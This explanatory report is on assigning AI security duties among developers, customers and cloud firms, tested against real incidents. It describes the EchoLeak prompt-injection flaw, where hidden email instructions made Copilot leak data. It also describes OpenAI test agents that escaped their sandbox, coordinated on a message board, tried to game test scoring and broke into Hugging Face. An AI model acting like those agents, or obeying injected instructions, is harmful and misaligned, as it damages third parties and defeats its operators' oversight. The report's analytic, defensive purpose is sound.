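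In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's account, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, says safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

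Two of these objections are directly relevant to a matrix. Without licences, a company could cite a report from an evaluator with little expertise as proof that it is doing a task. The override could also remove duties that California and New York have already created, and the federal bill may or may not replace them with equally strong ones, depending on its final text. Objections also come from the other side. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A large developer can gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, which is a reason to examine each duty and its cost, but this doesn't show that a duty to protect weights would be bad.

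### Why capable organisations leave work undone

Organisations often fail to protect systems even when they know how. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave an economic explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system don't suffer the losses if it breaks.

Anderson's best-known example is the cash machine. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually faced waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively. The technology was much the same, so Anderson attributed the difference to who had to pay.

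Suppose a security control costs a company *c* a year and cuts the chance of an incident from *p* to *q*. The incident would cause a total loss of *L*, of which the company bears a share *s*. Society gains from the control if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*, but the company gains only if *s* × (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a control costs $2 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million incident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of expected loss, so it is well worth buying. But if customers and strangers bear three quarters of the loss, the company spends $2 million to save only $1 million. The company would come out ahead only if it bore more than half the loss.

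Anderson also described how software markets make this worse. Early customers attract more customers, so a company has reason to release a product quickly and secure it later. Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay much extra for security. Saeri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. A developer that slows down to protect its weights bears the full burden, while much of the benefit goes to society. The argument is weaker for weights than for customers' data, because a developer also loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model. But the kind of damage depends on whether a rival or a criminal has the copy, and the developer doesn't bear all of it.

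### Placing the duty on the cheapest preventer

One response is to put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a developer can fix an unsafe default setting once for $10,000, and 5,000 customers would each spend $100 to find and change it, the customers would spend $500,000 in total. The developer should therefore have the duty, even though each customer's share is small. Many experts in the Delphi study used this reasoning when they favoured action by "upstream" developers.

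One participant objected, in a comment on discrimination, that holding a knife maker responsible for knife crime would eventually produce blunt knives. Similarly, a developer that has to pay for every misuse of an agent may remove useful features that most customers handle safely. The calculation therefore has to include the value of the features a precaution removes, which is often harder to estimate than the precaution's cost.

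Responsibility is harder to assign when prevention needs more than one actor. A developer can write a fix for a flaw in an agent, but the fix protects nobody until customers install it. Suppose writing the fix costs the developer $1 million, and testing and installing it costs the customers another $1 million. Doing both cuts the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million, but doing only one doesn't reduce it at all.

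If the law puts the whole loss on the developer, the customers have no financial reason to install the fix, and a developer that expects them not to install it has little reason to write it. Splitting the loss equally is better but may still fail. Each side would save $2 million by spending $1 million if the other side also acts, but would waste the $1 million if it doesn't, so both could sensibly wait.

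Contracts can solve this when there are few parties. A developer can also install updates automatically, which puts both publishing and installing fixes under its control. When neither is practical, it is better to make each actor responsible for its own step, with a deadline that doesn't depend on the other actor. This is the main reason to make the rows of a matrix specific. A duty to "keep the agent secure" gives everyone a reason to wait for someone else, while duties to "publish a fix within 30 days" and "install it within 14 days" don't. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", where many share a responsibility and nobody holds it.

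### The cloud model and its limits

Cloud companies already divide security this way and call it shared responsibility. If a customer rents a bare virtual computer, the cloud company protects the building and hardware, and the customer updates the operating system. If the customer buys a finished email service, the cloud company handles nearly everything, and the customer is responsible only for who has an account and what they do with it.

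Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with three layers that start with finished applications such as chatbots. It complains that AI vendors often dismiss real attacks as "social engineering" or customer misuse. Its author works for a security firm, but the complaint deserves attention because a vendor that calls a flaw out of scope in effect moves the duty to someone else, and the customer may not know it.

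The cloud model works for protecting weights, because the customer of a closed model never has them. It works less well for prompt injection, where the damage depends on both how easily the model follows hidden instructions and what the customer lets it do. These two factors are hard to separate, so each company can blame the other. NHI Mgmt Group argues that an agent's developers may be formally responsible for it, but control belongs to whoever can limit its tools and revoke its access while it is running. For prompt injection, the provider and the customer both need marks in the matrix, against different tasks.

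### A worked matrix for six tasks

The travel company from the earlier example is based in the EU and uses an agent to read customers' emails and change bookings. It rents a closed frontier model from a developer, connects the model to its own systems and doesn't train it further. A separate cloud company runs the data centres. The mark "Shown" means that public evidence confirms at least some actors of that kind do the task. A real company in this position would replace these general marks with evidence about its own suppliers.

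| Task | Developer | Travel company | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Able, obliged, not shown | Not able | Able, obliged in part, not shown |
| Check the training data | Able in part, not obliged, not shown | Not able | Not able |
| Limit the agent's permissions | Able, not obliged, shown in some products | Able, obliged, not shown | Not able |
| Receive reports of flaws | Able, obliged for some products from December 2027, shown | Able, not obliged, not shown | Able for its own service only |
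| Monitor the system in use | Able in part, obliged for serious incidents, shown in part | Able in part, obliged in part, not shown | Able for its own machines only |
| Warn affected third parties | Able in part, obliged in some cases, not shown | Able in part, obliged in some cases, not shown | Able for its own customers only |

**Protecting the weights.** The developer holds the weights and must protect them under Article 55, which the Commission can enforce. Its ability is limited, and the SL5 Task Force, whose draft standard covers the strongest attackers, doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The "not shown" mark reflects the lack of outside tests, since the assessors now working inside OpenAI are not checking whether a thief could copy the weights. The cloud company controls the machines. The EU's NIS2 directive requires it to manage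 risks to its networks but doesn't mention model weights, so the contract between the two companies should name who checks the staff with physical access.

**Checking the training data.** Only the developer can do this here, and only partly, because poisoning is so hard to spot before training. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document where their data came from and how they filtered it. Those records could help an investigator later, but the requirement doesn't extend to looking for tampering. If the travel company trained the model further on its own emails, it would need its own marks for that data. Almost half the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey trained other people's models further, so for many companies this cell shouldn't be empty.

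**Limiting the agent's permissions.** The travel company decides which accounts the agent can use. Because the files contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires suitable security, and national data protection authorities can fine the company if it falls short. The developer can help by supplying safe defaults and controls. Wang and colleagues found limits on access in 16 of 21 agent products, so some developers provide them, but this doesn't show that customers switch them on. For its own "doing" mark, the travel company would need a dated list of what the agent can open and change, and a test by someone outside the team that set it up.

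**Receiving reports of flaws.** This row has the clearest evidence. OpenAI accepts reports from outsiders and publishes records of some flaws, but many other vendors' disclosure policies don't mention AI. The travel company should check whether its supplier's policy covers prompt injection, since a policy that covers only faulty code could exclude the attack that matters most here. The company also needs its own address for receiving reports, because a customer who gets somebody else's booking details will contact the travel company first.

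**Monitoring the system in use.** The developer can see the prompts and the model's answers, while the travel company can see activity in its booking system, so neither can easily see the whole attack. A hidden instruction may look harmless to the developer, and the booking change it causes may look like ordinary business to the travel company. Developers' threat reports show that they do some monitoring, but not how much they miss. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the developer to track and report serious incidents, which is less than watching for every attack. The travel company's duty comes from GDPR's general security requirement, because the AI Act's monitoring rules for deployers will cover only high-risk uses. A useful test is to plant a harmless instruction in an email and see which company notices, and how soon.

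**Warning affected third parties.** Who must give the warning depends on who needs it. If the agent leaks customers' passport details, GDPR requires the travel company to tell them when the risk to them is high, and a developer that processes the data on the company's behalf must alert the company. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the developer's own app, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the developer to inform the affected users. But if the hijacked agent attacks a hotel's booking system, neither law gives the travel company or the developer a general duty to warn the hotel. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance of October 2026 recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary.

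Even a willing company might struggle to send that last warning. The travel company may know which hotel the agent contacted but not what it did there, while the developer may have a record of the agent's actions but no contact at the hotel. So this row should be split in two, one for handing over the records and one for warning the hotel. The travel company can make the first a legal duty now by adding a deadline to its contract with the developer.

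## Checking the assignment against real vulnerabilities and incidents

People usually fill in a responsibility matrix when nothing has gone wrong, so it can look complete and still fail in an emergency. Testing it means answering six questions about a real case: who found the flaw, whom they told, who could fix it, who did fix it, who warned the people affected, and who bore the losses.

The next step is to compare the answers with the marks in the cells. An actor marked "able" should be among those who could have fixed the flaw, and an actor marked as doing a task should have done it in this case. The question about payment tests the incentives, because if one company paid for damage it couldn't prevent, another probably could have prevented it and didn't pay.

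Public cases are a biased sample because they include only those that people noticed and decided to talk about. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think AI agents may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times in the summer of 2026. A matrix that passes on the known cases could still fail on cases that never became public.

### How ordinary software flaws get fixed

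Conventional software has a well-established routine for handling flaws. A researcher who finds one reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the researcher will publish the details whether or not a fix exists. The flaw gets an identifier in the CVE list. The maker writes a fix and publishes a notice of what customers should install. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report, and the private period gives customers some protection from attackers who would otherwise read about the flaw first.

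The position paper *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, traces this system to the start of the CVE list in 1999. The system has grown to include severity scores and a catalogue of common types of weakness, but requesting an identifier is still voluntary and unpaid. The paper argues that stretching the system to cover AI is "doomed to fail".

One reason is that a model's behaviour can't be repaired like a faulty line of code. If a model follows instructions hidden in an email, its developer can train it to do so less often or put a filter in front of it, but a different wording may still work. It therefore isn't clear when the developer can close the vulnerability report. Cutting the attack's success rate from 20% to 2% is a real improvement, but an attacker who can send a thousand emails may still succeed about 20 times.

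Many models also share the same weakness. An altered input that fools one image classifier may well fool others from different companies. A researcher who finds such an attack would have to write to every developer that might be affected, and each could reasonably ask for proof that the attack works on its own model. By contrast, a CVE record works well for a bug in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, because it has version numbers and maintainers.

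The people involved may not agree that there is a flaw, for example when a vendor blames the customer for misuse. Disputed reports are also hard to check. Bieringer and colleagues point out that others often can't reproduce an attack without the model or its data, which the company treats as confidential.

Reporting systems for general AI incidents don't solve these problems, because they record harm. The draft standards that the paper examines build on a 29-field format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The fields include who was harmed and how, but none describes the attacker or what the attacker exploited. Reports in this format are enough for counting incidents but give a security team little to act on.

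In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. The largest was the OECD's, with more than 4,500 entries. MITRE had 31 case studies, and Grosse and colleagues had gathered 32 anonymous reports. Most of the collections relied on research papers and news stories. Only three took direct submissions, so an organisation that wanted to report an attack on its own system had few places to send it.

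### From the 2022 workshop to 2026

Experts were more hopeful in July 2022, when CSET and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop for people from industry, universities, law and government. According to CSET, most participants wanted researchers and companies to try extending existing security processes to AI. They also recommended that organisations using AI share information about threats, that American regulators explain how AI fits their existing rules, and that governments provide test facilities or enable audits as well as writing standards.

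The workshop participants saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws to address attacks on AI systems. That view was reasonable where a person attacks a model, since existing law already covered much of what an attacker would do. The participants were not asked about a model that breaks into someone's computers without anyone intending it.

The experiment they wanted has partly succeeded. Some companies now issue identifiers for flaws in their AI products or accept reports of prompt injection, and EU law requires many software makers to report exploited flaws. "Doomed to fail" is therefore too strong for products. It is more accurate for weaknesses in the underlying models, because there is no shared way to report a problem to all the developers it affects.

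Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee AI security reporting and guide the organisations involved. It could pass a report about a shared weakness to many developers at once and settle some disputes over what counts as a vulnerability or incident. It would need developers' trust to see confidential models and some authority over developers to get problems fixed, and it could be hard to have both.

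### A prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents, shows how far the ordinary process can go. Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, called it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might read the email during its search and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

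Microsoft built Copilot around OpenAI's models, and each customer decided which files its employees, and therefore Copilot, could open.

| Question | Answer | What to check in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it? | Aim Labs | Whether outside researchers may test the product |
| Whom did they tell? | Microsoft, privately, in January 2025 | Whether the vendor accepts reports about prompt injection |
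| Who could fix it? | Microsoft, with partial remedies open to OpenAI and to customers | Whether all three have an "able" mark, against different tasks |
| Who did? | Microsoft, on its own servers | Whether anyone besides the vendor can confirm the fix |
| Who warned customers? | Microsoft and Aim Labs, publicly, in June 2025 | Whether customers hear about flaws that they don't have to patch |
| Who paid? | Microsoft paid for the repair, and customers carried the risk for months | Whether the contract covers losses in that period |

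The disclosure went fairly well by ordinary standards. Microsoft assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711, rated the flaw critical and said no customers had been affected. It published the record even though customers had nothing to install, which let them check their exposure. The repair took much longer than 90 days, and Aim Labs waited for it before publishing.

The repair closed one attack route through one product. It didn't make every model able to distinguish an email's contents from the user's instructions, so the record doesn't prove that Copilot is safe from prompt injection. Another company whose assistant is built on the same model also couldn't learn from Copilot's vulnerability identifier that its own product may have a similar weakness.

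Each of the three organisations could have reduced the damage in a different way. The model's developer could have made it better at resisting such instructions, which would have helped every product built on it. Microsoft could control what Copilot did with material from outsiders and where it could send information. Customers could not remove the flaw, but they could limit the damage by restricting access to their most sensitive files. A single row called "prevent prompt injection" would hide these differences and make Microsoft's repair look like the whole remedy, even if the other two tasks were still undone.

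### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

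The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI describes in its technical report. Readers can also use that report and Hugging Face's statement to trace who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
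| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, a software tool it hosted, and told the tool's maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered the attack |
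| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Ordinary disclosure worked for the flaw in Artifactory because JFrog heard about it within about a day of OpenAI discovering the takeover and could repair the product. But from 8 July, agents found other ways through the same tool. Reporting one flaw did not change the agents' readiness to look for others, which was OpenAI's responsibility to fix.

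Several other organisations contributed to the harm. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these. JFrog's and Hugging Face's software had previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in a public dataset. A map based on causal influence alone would spread responsibility widely, but only OpenAI could see the tests and stop them.

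OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate in hindsight and had improved the system in the meantime, but it had little reason to invent an account in which it could have prevented the attack. For July, the matrix should show that OpenAI could have monitored these tests but did not.

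The early warnings show why a cell needs more than a company's name, since the people with the information were not the ones with the authority. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet its responders had traced the activity to a message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

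#### What Hugging Face had to do alone

Hugging Face was responsible for its own systems and for its users, whoever the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also hired outside specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement, advised users to change their access tokens, and gave an address for anyone who thought they were affected. At that point, Hugging Face was paying to deal with a break-in caused by another company, and it didn't know which one.

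Its staff then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Few matrices would include this obstacle. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

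Hugging Face rightly doesn't treat this as an argument against safeguards, since an attacker could easily pose as an investigator. The practical remedy is to vet defenders before they need help. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, but by then the urgent work was over. The matrix needs a row for giving defenders emergency access to capable models. It should list the model providers and state that customers must apply in advance.

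#### Who warned everyone else

The incident involved other outsiders besides Hugging Face. In its July updates, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Agents also took control of a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud company. Some copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

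OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly. That is a sensible first step, because the services can lock the accounts. But warning the victims takes at least one more step, since each service then has to tell its account holders what OpenAI's agents did. A public statement from OpenAI can confirm at most that it notified the services.

#### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the report says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

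The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish who at OpenAI should have acted. It did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, OpenAI's planned repairs, the earlier activity in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed problems come from OpenAI itself. The company admits enough mistakes to make its account credible, but a matrix should record that nobody independent has confirmed this part.

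The team also acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure is useful to readers. Johnson quotes critics who ask why AI companies rely on small non-profits in such cases instead of established incident response firms. OpenAI used both, since CrowdStrike, a large security company, helped check its technical findings. But OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike as its adviser, not as an investigator who answers to the victims.

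Other companies running similar tests had to wait more than five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role for a full account of how the controls had failed. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. According to Fortune, Hugging Face published a 23-page account a few days later, with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report did not come out until 26 August.

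The public databases didn't supply the missing information. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry dated 20 July, classed the event as an incident because it had harmed property and an organisation's assets. The entry could not identify the source because OpenAI hadn't yet come forward. Its text was AI-generated from public information, so researchers could use it to count such events, but another victim could not learn from it whom to call.

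### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and so created a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with the public at large. The second is that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

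Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own timeline gives this claim considerable support. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May, responders found the message board in June, and the company restarted its tests a day after telling JFrog about the takeover of Artifactory. In OpenAI's defence, the agents relied on flaws that nobody had known about, and the company had tried to block the routes it found in early July. It could hardly have predicted the exact path to Hugging Face, but it had good reason to expect that agents that had escaped their limits once would try again.

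OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI's objection to being singled out may be fair, since other developers' models also broke into real systems that summer. But the objection is a weak answer on foreseeability, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

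Until a court decides, the matrix should show this duty as disputed. An allegation is not evidence that OpenAI broke the law, and a settlement might leave the legal question open. A trial court ruling for the state wouldn't bind other courts, although other developers would probably take it as a warning. The case could still change their incentives, since making a company give up profits removes some of the reward for moving too fast, but that remedy wouldn't necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

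### What the October practices would change

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers definitions that help separate the two cases. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an agent misbehaves because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the guidance treats its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

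Under these definitions, an attack through the Copilot flaw would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face break-in was both a control incident, with OpenAI's agents as the source, and a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as the target. A control incident doesn't have to affect outsiders, so the takeover of Artifactory would qualify too, and the unauthorised internet access in May probably would. The guidance also defines a near-miss as a case in which no control incident happened but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

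The distinction helps decide who should make repairs. When an agent acts without instructions, the developer has to examine its training and the controls around it. If an attacker instructed the agent, the product's maker also has to examine what input outsiders can give the model, and the customer has to examine what the agent can access.

Knowing the cause of an incident is much less useful for deciding whom to warn than for assigning repairs. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was involved or whether a person had directed the agent. A victim needs to know what the intruder took, whatever the cause. In a matrix, the cause should therefore affect the rows on repair but not the rows on warning.

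In one episode on the message board, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. The action was probably uninstructed in the guidance's sense, because the second agent was neither the operator nor an outside attacker. If a criminal had posted the same message, the action would have counted as instructed.

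The agencies list severity scores for incidents among the areas that need future work. The three practices on reporting are voluntary, like the rest of the guidance, so Parnes is right that victims remain exposed. But the agencies did consider victims, since they devoted a practice to affected parties and gave them a way to contact developers. A better test is whether the practices would have helped Hugging Face.

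A reporting channel at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face before 20 July, because Hugging Face didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's. It would have had to contact every developer with a capable model, and anyone running a downloaded model could have been responsible too. The advice to coordinate with affected parties might not have changed much either, because the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found out.

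Notifying the government might have helped more. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of Artifactory in early July, an agency that also received Hugging Face's report could have compared the two and asked OpenAI to check its logs. This might have identified the source a few days earlier. Hugging Face would have benefited only modestly because it had already contained the intrusion. Account holders on the other services may not have noticed anything, so they could have gained more. This would require an agency responsible for matching victims' reports with developers' records, and no public body with a role in AI security clearly has that job.

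### Signs that a matrix is wrong

The clearest sign of a problem in the responsibility map is that each party holds another responsible. After a prompt injection, the model's developer can say that the product should have filtered the email, the product's maker can blame the customer for granting overly broad permissions, and the customer can answer that it bought a finished product. Asking each organisation separately, in writing, what it would do in the first day after an attack and what it expects from the others can reveal such a disagreement in advance. If the answers conflict or leave gaps, that row of the map needs to be split.

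A matrix is also wrong if it records a duty that nobody can carry out. A company may have promised to warn victims but have no contacts at the organisations its agents could reach, or it may invite reports at an address that nobody reads at weekends. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. Sending a supplier a harmless test report on a Saturday would show whether it reaches someone as quickly.

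Sometimes the organisation that has to fix a problem learns of it from the press. OpenAI says that its own security alert started the investigation on 19 July, but Hugging Face had published a statement three days earlier. Anyone checking a matrix should compare the date of the first public report with the date the responsible organisation says it learned of the problem. If the public report came first, the organisation shouldn't have a "doing" mark for monitoring in that period, however good its systems are now.

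The alert of 27 June points to a less visible fault, in which someone sees the problem but doesn't stop it, and the warning never reaches the people who would. The cell then needs two job titles, one for the person who receives the alert and one for the person who can halt the work, and a time limit for the first to contact the second.

A single failure doesn't prove that an organisation never does a task. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw promptly but could not warn Hugging Face until a week after the break-in had ended. A single yes or no for "warns others" would therefore be inaccurate, so the matrix should record warnings to suppliers and warnings to victims separately, each with its own evidence and date.

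## Finding and ranking the work that nobody does

After someone checks a responsibility matrix against real incidents, some rows will still have no actor with a duty, or none seen doing the work. Some of these rows need money and staff, and others are empty for good reasons. There are usually too many to deal with at once, so the last step is to decide which gaps are real and which to fill first.

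Counting documents can't establish whether anyone does a task, since companies may do it without writing about it, and dozens of documents may recommend a task that hardly anyone carries out. When few documents cover a task, that is a reason to look more closely at whether anyone does it.

### Does the guidance still stop at design?

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues divided an AI system's life into design, development, deployment and monitoring. They found that most research and guidance up to 2023 dealt with design. For each of the later stages, they cited a single published standard as an example. They noted that agencies, standards bodies, non-profits and companies were already writing advice on those stages, and called for experiments to test whether it worked.

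Much of this gap has closed, at least in published guidance. In 2024, government agencies published advice on deploying AI, and in April 2026 they published advice on adopting agents. ETSI's 2025 standard has principles on monitoring, updates and disposal, and the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers incidents during training.

The newer documents still cluster around certain subjects. RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists and briefly describes 23 AI security frameworks and standards. Four are mainly about threat modelling, which usually happens early in a project, but none of the descriptions mentions monitoring or incident response. The descriptions are a crude guide, since the list includes the international guidelines of November 2023, which do cover operation. Still, the descriptions suggest that few of these documents are mainly about monitoring.

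In July 2025, CoSAI named monitoring and incident response among the areas that most needed investment, and its review explains why they are difficult. In a conventional break-in, defenders can disconnect an infected machine or block the attacker's address. A prompt injection is harder to contain because it arrives as ordinary language, through a service that customers may be using at the time. CoSAI suggests restricting access to the affected model, filtering its answers for sensitive data, and keeping the prompts and answers as evidence. Recovery is also slower. A security team can check that it has removed malware, but after an attack on a model it has to watch the model's behaviour for some time and work out which earlier decisions the attack influenced.

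This advice is sensible, but CoSAI gives no measurements of how well it works. The remaining lifecycle gap is a shortage of tested methods, which another framework wouldn't fill. A university could run the tests with a company that operates a real system, since the company has the logs and the university has a reason to publish the results.

### How one study ranked the possible projects

Gekker and colleagues have published the most explicit ranking of work needed in AI security. They first interviewed five of the 30 senior experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop then proposed more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers also searched public sources from roughly the past five years for existing work on each project, leaving out student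 projects, hackathon demonstrations and ideas that nobody had put into practice.

The study scored 68 projects with this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "plus one" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the value. This is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the groups, but it counts a large national programme the same as a small one.

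Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them to a much wider scale. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They based these numbers on the wording of the guide the experts used.

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance, at 46.89, followed by sharing government intelligence with AI laboratories, at 46.75. A public hub of AI security resources was the most cost-effective project, at 2.29, but it scored lowest for importance among the 20 projects with published scores, at 8.75. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked second for cost-effectiveness and eighth for importance, the only project in the top ten on both measures. The paper left them off its main list of cost-effective priorities because it placed them on the importance list.

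### Why a low score doesn't prove that an area is crowded

Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the bottom half of the formula, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | About 21 |
| A body for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 | About 474 |

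The experts rated the two projects about equally important, so nearly all the difference in cost-effectiveness comes from the denominator. (Because the paper rounds the second score to 0.08, the true figure could be between about 446 and 505.) A funder might conclude that many organisations already share information about AI incidents and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because the denominator combines effort with the number of existing projects. It is about 22 times as large for the sharing body as for the audit protocols. If both areas had the same number of existing projects, setting up the body would take about 22 times as much effort as writing the protocols. If both took the same effort and one group was already writing audit protocols, about 44 groups would have to be working on the sharing body. Many combinations in between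 would also fit, and the paper doesn't publish the effort scores or the project counts separately.

The paper's discussion suggests that effort explains at least part of the difference. Gekker and colleagues say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinates only some of the leading companies. A broader body would need rules on membership, funding and confidentiality, and would have to address companies' fears about competition law and liability. A funder who took the low score to mean that the area is already covered could therefore avoid it, when the real problem is that the work is hard.

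The bottom half also affects the cost-effectiveness ranking far more than importance does. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the highest importance is about five times the lowest, but the bottom half ranges from about 4 for the resource hub to roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect models while they run. The ranking therefore mostly separates easy or neglected projects from hard or popular ones.

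### How one rating can change the order

The importance ranking is sensitive to the conversion. Suppose that seven of ten experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. The converted average is (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37. If one expert changes a 5 to a 4, the converted average falls to (8 × 10 + 2 × 100) ÷ 10 = 28. On the original scale, the average would fall only from 4.3 to 4.2. In the published ranking, a score of 37 would rank eighth, while 28 would miss the top ten.

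The same thing happened with the real ratings, which a reader can sometimes reconstruct from the published averages. The deterrence strategy's nine ratings were four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. The information-sharing body's nine ratings were three 5s, four 4s, a 3 and a 2. Both projects average exactly 4 on the original scale, but after conversion the strategy scores 46.89 and ranks first, while the body scores 37.89 and ranks seventh.

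The conversion may still reflect what the experts meant. If they understood a 5 to mean "many times more important than a 4", the project with more 5s should rank higher. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can amplify extreme ratings, and they publish the spread of ratings on both scales. Even so, the order of the top ten is too unreliable to use for choosing between two projects.

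### Who took part and what the search could find

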